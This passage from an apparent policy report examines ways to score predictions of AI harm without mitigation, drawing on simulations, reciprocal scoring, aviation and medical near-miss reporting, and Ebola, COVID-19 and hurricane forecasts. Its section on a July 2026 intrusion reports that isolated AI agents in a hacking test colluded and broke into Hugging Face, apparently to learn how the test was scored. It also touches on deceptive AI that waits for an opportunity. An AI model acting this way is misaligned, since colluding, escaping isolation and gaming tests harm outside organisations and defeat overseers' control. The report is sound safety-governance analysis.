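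Reweighting could work for common safeguards, such as spam filters or request limits, against common harms. It is much less promising for the most capable systems. There are only a few leading developers, compared with 43,190 liver patients, and they tend to adopt similar safeguards. If no developer ever releases a very dangerous model without protection, the chance *e* is zero and there are no outcomes to reweight. A worldwide catastrophe would also leave no untreated group.

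### Running an artificial world twice

In a simulation, a researcher can return to the same starting point, change one thing, and see both outcomes. IARPA, an American agency that funds research for the intelligence services, used this idea in a programme on counterfactual forecasting. When intelligence analysts review a failure, they usually conclude that another method would have worked better, and that conclusion becomes a lesson for next time. *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, which sets out the programme's aims, notes that hardly anyone had measured whether such claims were accurate.

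In an IARPA programme, hundreds of people predicted what would have happened in complex simulations, so researchers could compare their answers with the actual results. IARPA says the programme helped analysts answer counterfactual questions correctly, but its summary doesn't include figures for how much they improved.

Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) describe a newer test and report detailed results in *ForecastBench-Sim*. The test uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight one another. The forecasters, mostly AI models, each receive a report on a game at turn 60 and answer questions about later turns, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities by turn 240.

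For counterfactual questions, Lee and colleagues copy the saved game at turn 60 and change something in the copy. In one version they switch a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they give it 500 gold. They tell the AI model about the change, ask for a new forecast, let the altered game run, and score the forecast against what happens.

They measured how much each model gained by taking the change into account by scoring its original and new forecasts against the altered game and taking the difference between the two Brier scores. All nine models improved on average, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

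A follow-up test on one model, Claude Opus 4.5, makes these gains look less impressive. It scored 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when the question included an "if" clause that changed nothing. When the government really became a republic, its score worsened to 0.360. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model responded to the change rather than to the wording. But 0.360 is worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by always answering 50%. A positive gain only means that a model did better than it would have by ignoring the change.

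People also found the game hard. In a pilot, ten participants answered 24 questions about two games, and their average forecast was no more accurate than giving every possible answer the same probability. Lee and colleagues consider the pilot too small to compare people with AI models, and they call the tests with altered games demonstrations.

Models that are good at predicting Freeciv games may not be good at forecasting AI misuse. Across 30 models, rankings on the game's ordinary questions had a correlation of 0.43 with rankings on a benchmark of real-world forecasts, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. This suggests some shared ability, but the comparison leaves out the counterfactual questions, because nobody can score those in the real world. Opponents who adapt are also a large part of the problem in AI misuse. Freeciv's computer opponents follow fixed rules, and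 Lee and colleagues point out that the results may therefore not apply to human-like opponents who adapt.

Unlike a real experiment, a simulation can be repeated from the same starting position. Lee and colleagues suggest running it many times with different random events, then comparing each forecast with how often the predicted event occurred. If an outage happened in 180 of 1,000 runs, an 18% forecast would be exactly right. In the real world, the six months without a classifier could happen only once, with either an outage or no outage.

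For an AI registry, a simulation would mainly test the forecaster. A good record on altered games would be a reason to take someone's 18% forecast more seriously, but it would not score that forecast. Simulations of the actual hazard would be more relevant than Freeciv. Other fields have tried something similar by re-running a forecasting model with the conditions that actually occurred. AI developers can test an AI model with its safeguards removed.

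### Grading forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring does not need an outcome. Karger and colleagues proposed it for questions that nobody can ever resolve. Forecasters split into two groups that do not communicate, and each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast. Forecasters earn more the closer their predictions are to that median.

Predicting another group's answer should lead to the truth, the argument goes, because if everyone in that group is skilled and working hard, the best way to predict their answer is to work hard on the question yourself.

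Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three have settled on any of these answers, none of them has a reason to change it alone, because doing so would lose the prize. They could therefore all say zero and win the prize.

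To rule this out, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always does the serious work, that Bob and Charlie know it, and that everyone expects careful forecasters to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie then have to do the work too in order to match her.

A more general version of the argument gives each forecaster a private clue about the true answer, such as the result of their own research. The forecaster wants to minimise

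*a*(*f* − *t*)² + *b*(*f* − *m*)² + the cost of effort

Here *f* is the forecast, *t* is the truth and *m* is the average of everyone else's forecasts. The weights *a* and *b* measure how much the forecaster cares about being right and about winning the prize. If everyone's clues are correct on average, a forecaster's own clue is the best guess of both *t* and *m*, so the best strategy is to report it.

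The weak point is the assumption that the clues are correct on average. Agreement is evidence of truth only if the forecasters do not share the same mistake. If they all rely on a flawed study that makes their clues 10 points too high, they will still agree and win their prizes, but their shared answer will be 10 points too high.

Karger and colleagues reported two studies in a preprint that was not peer reviewed. In the first, 1,284 people recruited online answered ten questions in early June 2021 about what would happen on 30 June, including the temperature in New York, the price of oil and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. Because the outcomes would become known, the researchers could check whether reciprocal scoring made people less accurate. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. In one group, the five people who best matched the real outcomes would win $100. In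 another, the five who best matched the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters" would win $100. In the third, five winners would be drawn by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters, people who have finished in the top 2% across several forecasting tournaments, also answered the questions.

| Group | People | Error of the middle estimate | Error across the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
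| Prize for matching the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prize for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prize by lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The table gives the median error in each group, on a scale where zero is the average for the lottery group and lower is better. On the main measure, people who tried to match the superforecasters did as well as people who tried to match reality, but the first group did slightly worse when the researchers considered the full range of their estimates. Both groups clearly beat the lottery group.

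Some of the benefit may come from people trying harder because there was a prize for matching a respected panel. The participants were not especially good at predicting the panel. Those paid to match the superforecasters put new COVID-19 cases in India at about 122,000, while the superforecasters' median was about 75,000. Extra effort would still be useful for an AI registry, where otherwise nobody has a reason to work hard on the no-mitigation prediction.

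The second study produced the COVID-19 forecasts. Two teams of a dozen forecasters with strong records, from exercises such as FOCUS, spent two weeks on 11 policies and two combinations. These are their median estimates of the lives each would save in 2020:

| Policy | Lives saved in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Mask mandate, free masks and stay-at-home order together | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 |
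| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 | 22,250 |
| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 |
| School closures, vaccine prize and contact tracing together | 20,000 |
| Producing and mailing out free masks | 16,500 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 |
| $100 billion for testing | 13,500 |
| Closing indoor dining | 10,250 |
| Closing universities | 10,000 |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 7,500 |
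| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 |

The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83, although they had not communicated. Some later research also supports the ranking. Karger and colleagues cite a study of 114 European areas in which restrictions on gatherings of more than 30 people were among the least effective measures. The evidence for stay-at-home orders, described in the previous section, was less favourable.

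The forecasters also predicted total deaths, which could be checked against reported deaths, and they did badly. Their median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, but the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths and gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. By late September the country had already reported nearly 317,000. Their ranking of policies could still be right, but these errors are a good reason not to treat a panel's shared estimate as a measurement.

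Of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they always reported their true beliefs, but seven said they sometimes did not. Those seven estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. The most common reason they gave was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong.

Private information causes a more serious problem for AI. A forecaster who knows something the other group does not will score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But if a developer's unpublished tests show that its model is unusually dangerous, no number of outsiders could find out. The method would push an insider who knew about the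 tests towards the outsiders' answer. The developer would have to show both groups the relevant results before they forecast.

If both groups of forecasters consist of people who already worry about AI, or of people who don't, they may agree because they share the same assumptions. Karger and colleagues mention related work in which forecasters tried to predict the views of four schools of thought about China. An AI registry could ask forecasters to predict the views of a panel of sceptics and a panel of safety researchers. If both panels put the risk without the classifier near 18%, their agreement would be much more persuasive than agreement within either panel.

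The methods suit different kinds of prediction, and a registry could use several of them for the same entry.

| Method | What judges observe | Main assumptions | What it cannot score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | The real outcome without the measure, when chance selects it | The developer will obey the lottery, and forecasters believe it will | Predictions about harms too serious to risk |
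| Reweighting | Real outcomes for others who went without | Records include everything that affects both the choice and the risk, every kind of case sometimes goes without, and cases do not affect one another | Measures that everyone adopts, and harms that affect the whole world at once |
| Simulated worlds | Both outcomes, in an artificial world | Skill in the simulation carries over to reality | The real-world prediction itself |
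| Reciprocal scoring | Other forecasters' estimates | Forecasters work hard, have the same information and do not share the same mistake | Whether the agreed answer is true |

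## What can near-miss reporting in aviation and medicine contribute?

Even if a predicted harm never happens, some events may come close to it. Aviation and medicine have collected reports of such near misses for decades, and an AI registry could use similar reports to check parts of a prediction about what would happen without mitigation.

The American system for reporting aviation near misses began after a crash near Washington. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control on the way into Dulles Airport, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators learned that a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline told its own pilots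 about the incident, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

The earlier flight hurt nobody, but it was good evidence that the hazard was real and that the usual precautions did not stop it. If the controller had corrected the mistake in time, the flight would have been equally good evidence of the hazard, and also evidence that one barrier worked. Some medical writers use "near miss" only for errors that somebody catches, and call the lucky escapes "no-harm events". Anyone assigning credit needs this distinction to avoid giving credit for luck.

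Reviewers can also use near misses to estimate what would have happened without a particular barrier. Suppose the developer in the invented example keeps its classifier running for six months, and reviewers then trace all 40 serious attack attempts through the three safeguards.

| Safeguard | Attempts that reach it | Attempts it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 40 | 30 |
| Refusal training | 10 | 6 |
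| Account bans | 4 | 3 |

One attacker gets past every safeguard, but the target happens to have repaired the flaw the day before, so there is no outage. Without the classifier, all 40 attempts would have reached the model. If the model had still refused 60% of them and bans had still stopped three quarters of the remaining 16, four attackers would have got through instead of one.

The estimate is better than a guess because it is based on real attempts, but it assumes the later safeguards would have worked equally well on the requests the classifier blocked. If those were mostly crude requests that the model would have refused anyway, the estimate of four is too high. The three-quarters figure for bans also comes from only four cases.

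### How NASA collects reports

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, helps fund it, but NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the body that can suspend their licences. Anyone can send a report. Of the 8,846 reports that arrived in February 2026, 4,695 came from airline and air taxi pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants and 266 from air traffic controllers.

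According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA can send an alert, without identifying details, to whoever has the authority to fix the problem. Analysts group reports about the same event and may telephone a reporter for clarification. They then remove the reporter's name and address, return the top strip of the form as proof of filing, and destroy the original. Coded versions of selected reports go into a public database. In 2018 AOPA, an association of American aircraft owners and pilots, put the share of reports included at about 7%.

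Reporters receive limited immunity. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the case meets four conditions:

- The pilot did not break the rule deliberately.
- The case involves no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot is unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they reported the event to NASA within ten days of it, or of when they should have known about it.

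Immunity is not the only reason people report. According to AOPA, about 42% of reports have nothing to do with broken rules.

By April 2026 NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. One report from 2023 concerned a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart that showed aircraft circling a navigation beacon in different directions. The FAA promised to correct the charts. NASA cannot order such corrections itself, and in its account of the system's first 50 years it calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". Half a century of near-miss reporting has therefore not produced a count of prevented accidents, which is the kind of figure that people arguing about AI safety would most like to have.

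### Grading how close an event came to disaster

Two flights can both land safely even though one of them came much closer to a crash. Around 2008 a group of aviation safety professionals called the ARMS working group developed a way to grade such events, called the Event Risk Classification. ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), a guide from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, explains that analysts answer two questions:

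1. If this event had turned into an accident, what would the most credible outcome have been?
2. How effective were the barriers that still stood between the event and that accident?

The most credible outcome is often milder than the worst one imaginable. If a luggage cart bumps a parked aircraft, a dented door is more credible than a fire that kills everyone on board.

The second question replaces the usual one of how likely the event is to happen again. Since the event has already happened, the analyst only has to judge what was left to stop it from getting worse. ICAO considers this much less subjective than an ordinary risk assessment, although it still requires some judgement.

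Each question has four possible answers, so together they form a grid of 16 boxes. If no accident could credibly have followed, the remaining barriers don't matter, so the four boxes in that row merge into one. That leaves 13 boxes, with values that rise steeply from 1 to 2,500.

| Event | Most credible accident | Barriers left | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1974 flight that narrowly missed the mountain | Loss of the aircraft and everyone on board | None, if only luck saved it | 2,500 |
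| The same early descent, but a controller corrects it with plenty of height to spare | The same | At least one that worked well | Much lower than 2,500 |
| A passenger's reading light fails | None | Irrelevant | 1 |

An airline can use the grades to decide what to investigate first, and can add them up over a year to see whether its operations are becoming riskier. On this scale, a flight like the one in 1974 outweighs 2,000 broken reading lights, whereas a simple count of reports would make the reading lights look like the bigger problem.

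European regulators leave analysts less discretion in judging how severe an accident could have been. Under EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* (2020), an analyst first identifies the most likely type of accident, then estimates the potential loss of life partly from the size of the aircraft and how close it was to populated areas. An AI scheme could similarly estimate severity partly from the number of organisations that rely on the affected system.

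AI developers have good reasons to be careful about borrowing the method. The ARMS working group no longer meets, nobody has reviewed the method since 2010, and ICAO notes that the method's developers never intended it for other industries. The method also assumes that accidents happen through one barrier failing after another, which fits an aircraft descending towards a mountain better than it fits many interacting AI agents. An AI developer would at least have to list its own barriers before using the grid.

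### What medicine borrowed

Hospitals had a larger safety problem than aviation and less information about it. In *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, Barach and Small (2000) cite an estimate that nearly 100,000 patients a year die preventable deaths in American hospitals. They looked for lessons in other industries' reporting systems and found that the established ones focused on near misses and gave people incentives to report them.

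Near misses happen between 3 and 300 times as often as events that harm a patient, so a hospital can learn from them sooner. Staff feel less guilt about an error that hurt nobody, and face little legal risk if they admit it. Investigators are also less prone to hindsight bias, because there is no harmful outcome to sway their judgment.

The best-known early study of intercepted errors is probably *Incidence of Adverse Drug Events and Potential Adverse Drug Events*, which Bates and colleagues published in 1995. They looked for drug injuries in two hospitals and for errors that could have caused one but did not. Staff intercepted many of the errors doctors made when ordering a drug, but hardly any of the errors made when giving it. A pharmacist and a nurse can both question a doctor's order, but nobody checks an injection after the nurse has given it.

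A low count of near misses doesn't necessarily mean that few errors occur. A hospital that records no intercepted errors at the bedside may have careful nurses, or it may have nothing in place to catch their mistakes. Likewise, if an AI agent can send money or delete files without anyone's approval, its developer will record few intercepted errors at that step even if the agent often makes mistakes.

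The reviewers in that study agreed much less about how severe each case was than about whether it was preventable. Reviewers for an AI registry are likely to disagree similarly when they grade harms that did not occur, so the registry should have at least two of them grade each event separately and publish every grade.

In the US, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 also protects some medical reports. Hospitals can send reports to approved patient safety organisations, and courts generally cannot order those reports to be disclosed in a lawsuit. The Act does not protect the patient's own medical record, so an injured patient can still find out what happened. AI developers might want a similar law before they report near misses, since they too could face liability.

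### Why counts of near misses can mislead

Barach and Small cite estimates that between 50% and 96% of harmful events in medicine go unreported each year. A hospital that receives 100 reports could therefore have had between 200 and 2,500 harmful events.

Near misses may be even easier to overlook. Lee (2021), in *Understanding nurses’ experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals*, interviewed nine nurses and found that some were slow to recognise near misses or found the reporting system confusing. The FAA gives similar reasons for gaps in aviation reports, including that some people have never heard of ASRS and others don't think an event is serious enough to report. It also warns that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data.

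Changes in the count are just as hard to interpret. ASRS received about 400 reports a month early on and 8,841 a month in 2023, but few people would conclude that flying had become 22 times as dangerous. Annual reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic stopped many flights. To interpret a change, an analyst needs to know how many flights there were and how willing people were to report. For AI, the equivalents are how much people used the model and how thoroughly the developer searched its logs.

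People who know about a near miss may still draw the wrong lesson from it. Dillon and Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants judged a spacecraft project manager who made the same decisions in every version, while the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure through luck. They judged the lucky manager much more like the successful one than like the one who failed. In another, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely dust storm. Those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive on, although the stated risk was the same.

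The participants' reasoning was partly reasonable, since a rover that survives many storms probably is tougher than its designers feared. But a few lucky escapes are weak evidence of that, and the experimenters had already told them the risk. An AI company that has had several minor incidents and no disaster could easily make the same mistake.

Near-miss reporting also assumes that many near misses usually precede a major harmful event and that they share its causes, according to *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a 2025 paper on hospital reporting. These assumptions are plausible for misread clearances and wrong doses. They're also plausible for much AI misuse, because attackers who fail usually leave traces.

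Near misses are much less certain to precede serious harm from an AI system that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to do damage, because such a system might produce none. Near-miss reports are therefore unlikely to reassure the people who worry most about that possibility, but those people could say in advance which smaller signs of deception, if any, they expect to see first.

### Do AI incident schemes cover near misses?

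Some definitions of an AI incident include near misses, but the most important laws cover them only partly or not at all. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions.

| Scheme | Does it cover near misses? |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, a public collection | Yes, it includes "near harm" events |
| AIAAIC Repository, another public collection | Yes, if the event becomes public and could cause harm |
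| Definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries | No |
| European Union's AI Act | No, its "serious incidents" require actual harm |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | In part |

California's law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York adopted the same definition. California normally requires developers to report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

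The public databases have wider definitions but less access. They depend mainly on news stories and voluntary reports, so they will rarely include a dangerous request that a company's classifier blocked. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI. Automated monitoring would not be enough on its own. In a study they cite of cloud services for generative AI, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

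Governments have not filled the gap. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026, reports that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Grading the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of these agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying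 to work out how the test was scored.

This was an actual incident, because the agents entered another company's systems. The harm was limited, so it was also a near miss for any larger harm that could have followed. The two aviation questions help judge how close it came to that larger harm.

Reviewers could disagree about the most credible worse outcome. Many organisations use files from Hugging Face, so an intruder who altered them could have harmed people far beyond the company. But the method is based on the most credible outcome rather than the worst, and agents pursuing a test score had no obvious reason to tamper with other people's files. A reviewer who gives weight to this might choose serious disruption at a single company. Another might reply that nobody had planned for the agents' goals, and choose the wider harm.

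The remaining barriers look weak on either view. Isolation had already failed. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers, so OpenAI's monitoring did not stop the attack while it was under way. Hugging Face's own defences may have limited the damage. The agents' narrow aim may have limited it too, but that aim was a matter of luck and does not count as a barrier.

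A high grade seems right, though probably not the highest. An exact number would be false precision, because the aviation grid has no row for this kind of harm and two careful reviewers could disagree about the first answer.

California's definition may not even cover an event like this one. Nobody died, so the event would have to qualify under the clause about deception. That clause excludes evaluations designed to produce deceptive behaviour. A hacking test isn't designed to do that, but someone would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that their behaviour revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

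### Combining reports with predictions

People who already worried about AI can call the Hugging Face intrusion a narrow escape, while sceptics can point out that it did little damage and that the companies dealt with it. Neither reading is easy to refute, because readers of a near-miss report decide what the event means after it has happened. Someone who registers a prediction, by contrast, says beforehand which events to expect.

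A registry could have developers predict near misses as well as harms. The developer in the invented example might register ranges for each stage in February, and in September reviewers could compare those ranges with the attempts they traced.

| What the developer predicts | Registered range | What reviewers find |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts | 30 to 50 | 40 |
| Share the classifier blocks | At least 70% | 75% |
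| Share of the rest that the model refuses | At least half | 60% |
| Attempts that get past all three safeguards | 0 to 2 | 1 |
| Attempts that would have got through without the classifier | 3 to 6 | 4, by estimate |

If each attacker who gets through has a 5% chance of causing an outage, the risk is 5% with the classifier, when one gets through, and about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴) without it, when four do. These figures are close to the 4% and 18% that the developer registered. The near misses support the developer's estimate of how many attackers would get through, but they do not test the assumed 5% chance that each one causes an outage. A sceptic who had registered "fewer than 10 serious attempts" would have been wrong, even though no outage occurred.

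For a fair comparison, the developer would also have to register how much of its logs reviewers will examine and how they will grade each event. Otherwise it could find more near misses just by examining more of its logs. The reviewers should not know what the developer predicted.

Some features of ASRS would not transfer well. NASA can hide a pilot's identity among hundreds of thousands of others, but there are only a few leading AI developers, so the details of a serious event will often reveal which one was involved. NASA also destroys the original reports, whereas a registry would need to keep them so that others could check the scoring. An independent body could hold the originals in confidence and publish only the counts and grades. This would keep the people who collect reports separate from the people who punish, which is NASA's most useful idea.

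Near-miss reports should also cover events that nobody predicted. If no one had registered a forecast that supposedly isolated agents would cooperate in an attack, the July intrusion could not confirm a prediction, but it would still be a good reason for developers to include such cooperation in the next predictions they register.

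## How have predictions of this kind fared in other fields?

Epidemiologists and climate scientists often publish predictions for conditions that may never occur, such as an epidemic with no public health response. Researchers have since scored some of these predictions. The scores rarely settled the debate, but some predictions were much easier to check than others, mostly because of what the forecasters had published alongside the headline figure.

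### Ebola in Liberia and Sierra Leone

By the end of August 2014, the World Health Organization had counted 3,685 cases of Ebola in West Africa. A month later, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. They projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015 if neither control measures nor people's behaviour changed. They estimated that there were 2.5 true cases for every reported one, which raised the projection to 1.4 million.

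They also published a scenario with intervention, in which the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if, by late December, about 70% of patients were in treatment units or at home with precautions such as safe burial.

The difference comes from how many people each patient infects. In the CDC model, a patient infects 0.3 people a day at home without isolation and 0.02 a day in hospital. Patients are infectious for six days, so each infects a total of 1.8 people at home or 0.12 in hospital. Combining these totals with the model's figures for Liberia gives the averages in the last row.

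| Where patients are | People each one infects | Share in August 2014 | Share in the intervention scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| In hospital | 0.12 | 10% | 25% |
| At home, with precautions | 0.18 | 8% | 45% |
| At home, without isolation | 1.8 | 82% | 30% |
| Average per patient | | 1.50 | 0.65 |

An epidemic grows if each case infects more than one other person on average, and shrinks if each infects fewer than one. Researchers can estimate this average while the epidemic is under way, so they have something to check even if the predicted 550,000 cases never occur.

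The agency checked its own projection in January. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) gives these totals for 27 December:

| Country | Projected cases without further action | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | 7,600 | 9,409 |

Liberia's figures alone could mean either that the response prevented 218,000 cases or that the projection was 28 times too high. Sierra Leone fits neither explanation well, because it had more reported cases with extra help than the model predicted without any. Better reporting could explain this, since by December CDC thought there were only two true cases for every reported one. With CDC's corrections, the projected and actual totals are both about 19,000. Either the response in Sierra Leone had achieved little by December, or the model underestimated how many cases there would have been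 without it.

In Liberia, weekly cases peaked at about 600 in mid-September, when foreign governments had only recently announced their main commitments, so it is hard to give the international response all the credit for the decline. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) attributes the lower estimates to treatment units, home care kits, community education and changes in behaviour. The agency's update does not estimate how many cases any of these prevented.

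Changes in behaviour are the hardest item on that list to interpret. If families stopped touching the bodies of the dead because an official programme taught them to, the response deserves the credit. If they stopped because they had seen their neighbours fall ill, they would probably have done so anyway, and 226,000 was never a realistic forecast for Liberia without a response. The projection excluded both kinds of change, so it can't be used to separate them. *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia* describes another model from 2014 that did allow hospital admissions and safe burials to change over time.

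Meltzer and colleagues warned that people might change their behaviour spontaneously and that it might be better to project only about three months ahead, but their longest projection ran for nearly five. Over two weeks the model did well, overestimating cases in Liberia by 9% and underestimating them in Sierra Leone by 7%. This accuracy is decent evidence that the model had roughly the right rate of spread for early September, but not that the disease would keep spreading at that rate.

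Other researchers estimated the average number of people each patient infected. In early September, *Estimating the Reproduction Number of Ebola Virus (EBOV) During the 2014 Outbreak* (Althaus, 2014) found no decline in this average in Liberia by the end of August. By late October, *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak* (Shaman, Yang and Kandula, 2014) found some evidence that growth there was slowing. A later model in *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic* put the average well below 1 in Liberia from mid-October, but at about 1.9 in Sierra Leone. This fits the difference between the two countries' case counts, but the model also put Liberia's average above 2.3 until mid-October, which is hard to reconcile with weekly cases that had peaked a month earlier.

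The modellers adjusted the share of isolated patients in the CDC model until its output matched the reported cases, so a good match could not confirm that isolation ended the growth. A stronger test would have been to measure the share of patients who were isolated, put it into the model, and see whether the model produced about 8,000 cases.

### Britain's unmitigated COVID-19 epidemic

The best-known recent prediction of what would happen without mitigation is probably Report 9 from Imperial College London, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs)* (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020). The report, published on 16 March 2020, predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain from an unmitigated epidemic. It assumed that each infected person would initially infect 2.4 others. The disease would then infect 81% of the population and kill 0.9% of those infected.

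The modellers also projected that isolating cases, quarantining their households and keeping people over 70 apart from others would halve the deaths. The strictest measures would reduce them to about 20,000, with a range of 5,600 to 48,000, according to *Scaling COVID-19 against inequalities*.

Ferguson and colleagues forecast 510,000 deaths in Britain from an epidemic with no control measures and no spontaneous change in behaviour. They called that scenario unlikely and thought it "highly likely" that people would change their behaviour significantly without any government order. Britain went into lockdown a week after their report came out, so nobody saw the unmitigated epidemic. The gap between 510,000 and the actual number of deaths therefore doesn't measure how many lives the lockdown saved or show that the forecast failed. Measuring the lockdown's effect would have required a forecast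 of deaths with voluntary precautions but no lockdown.

A separate team at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) estimated 250,000 to 470,000 deaths in an unmitigated British epidemic. The two estimates roughly agree on scale, which makes a large error in either less likely. But because both assume no mitigation, their agreement doesn't help us judge how much people would have done voluntarily to limit the spread.

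Parts of the forecast are easier to check. Ferguson and colleagues gave a 95% range of 0.4% to 1.4% for the share of infected people who would die. Researchers can compare this range with death counts and infection surveys from the real epidemic, because the share depends much less on lockdowns than the total number of deaths does.

Critics of Report 9 have focused on how the team built its model. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* points out that the report omits the precise algorithm, and *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work* describes the model as a repurposed influenza model that relied on limited early data.

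Later studies have asked narrower questions. *Cross-Country Comparisons of Covid-19* fitted a model to Britain's actual deaths and re-ran it with the lockdown three days earlier or later. Its result is probably more reliable than the estimate of 510,000 deaths, because a three-day shift is a small change from what happened. But the researchers fitted the model after the deaths had occurred, so they never made a public prediction of the total that could have proved wrong.

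### Hurricane Florence

In September 2018, when Hurricane Florence was two days from the American coast, a team of climate scientists published a forecast of how much climate change was adding to the storm. After the hurricane, the team scored its own forecast in *Forecasted attribution of the human influence on Hurricane Florence* (Reed, Stansfield and colleagues, 2020).

The researchers first used a weather model to simulate the storm ten times under actual conditions and ten times in a world without human-caused warming, where the sea off the Carolinas would be about 0.75°C cooler. They estimated the effect of climate change as the difference between the two sets. After the storm, they corrected the setup and ran 100 simulations of each world, keeping the 96 in each set that came ashore near the right place.

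| Estimated effect of climate change | Forecast before landfall | Analysis after the storm |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | Over 50% more | 4.9% more (± 4.6 percentage points) |
| Storm diameter | About 80 km larger | About 9 km larger |

Much of the error came from the simulations of the world without warming, in which the team had set the sea temperature wrongly. This exaggerated climate change's effect on sea temperature off North Carolina by 1 to 3°C. The team had also run too few simulations, but chance variation in a small sample is unlikely to explain a figure above 50%. When they drew random sets of ten from the later simulations, 95% of the estimates fell between −8% and 21%.

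The simulations of the real storm were good. Those in the later analysis produced an average maximum rainfall of 33.6 inches, compared with the actual 32.9 inches. This is worrying for an AI registry, because a judge who scored only the forecast of the actual storm would have found little wrong. The temperature mistake affected only the simulations of the counterfactual storm, which nobody could observe.

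Reed and colleagues concluded that the exercise showed that their method was credible, with "some quantitative modification to the best estimates". That wording understates the correction, since the figure fell by a factor of ten. There are still good reasons to believe the corrected estimate. Warmer air holds more moisture, and simple physics suggests an increase in rainfall of about 5% for Florence. Reed, Wehner and Zarzycki (2022), in *Attribution of 2020 hurricane season extreme rainfall to human-induced climate change*, later found increases of 5% to 10% across a whole season, though the two studies share three authors.

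The estimate also leaves out any effect of climate change on how likely such a hurricane was to form, because the simulations started with the hurricane already in place.

If the team had published only its later analysis, outsiders wouldn't know that its first estimate was ten times too high. Readers can now account for that error when judging the next forecast of this kind.

### Separating a climate model from its inputs

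A climate projection can be wrong because the model misrepresents the climate or because people emit more or less than the modellers assumed. Only the first is a fault in the science. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues developed a method for separating the two in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* and applied it to 17 projections published since 1970.

The method uses a quantity called forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences. Hausfather and colleagues first compared projected and actual warming over time. Then they compared warming per unit of forcing, using

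3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

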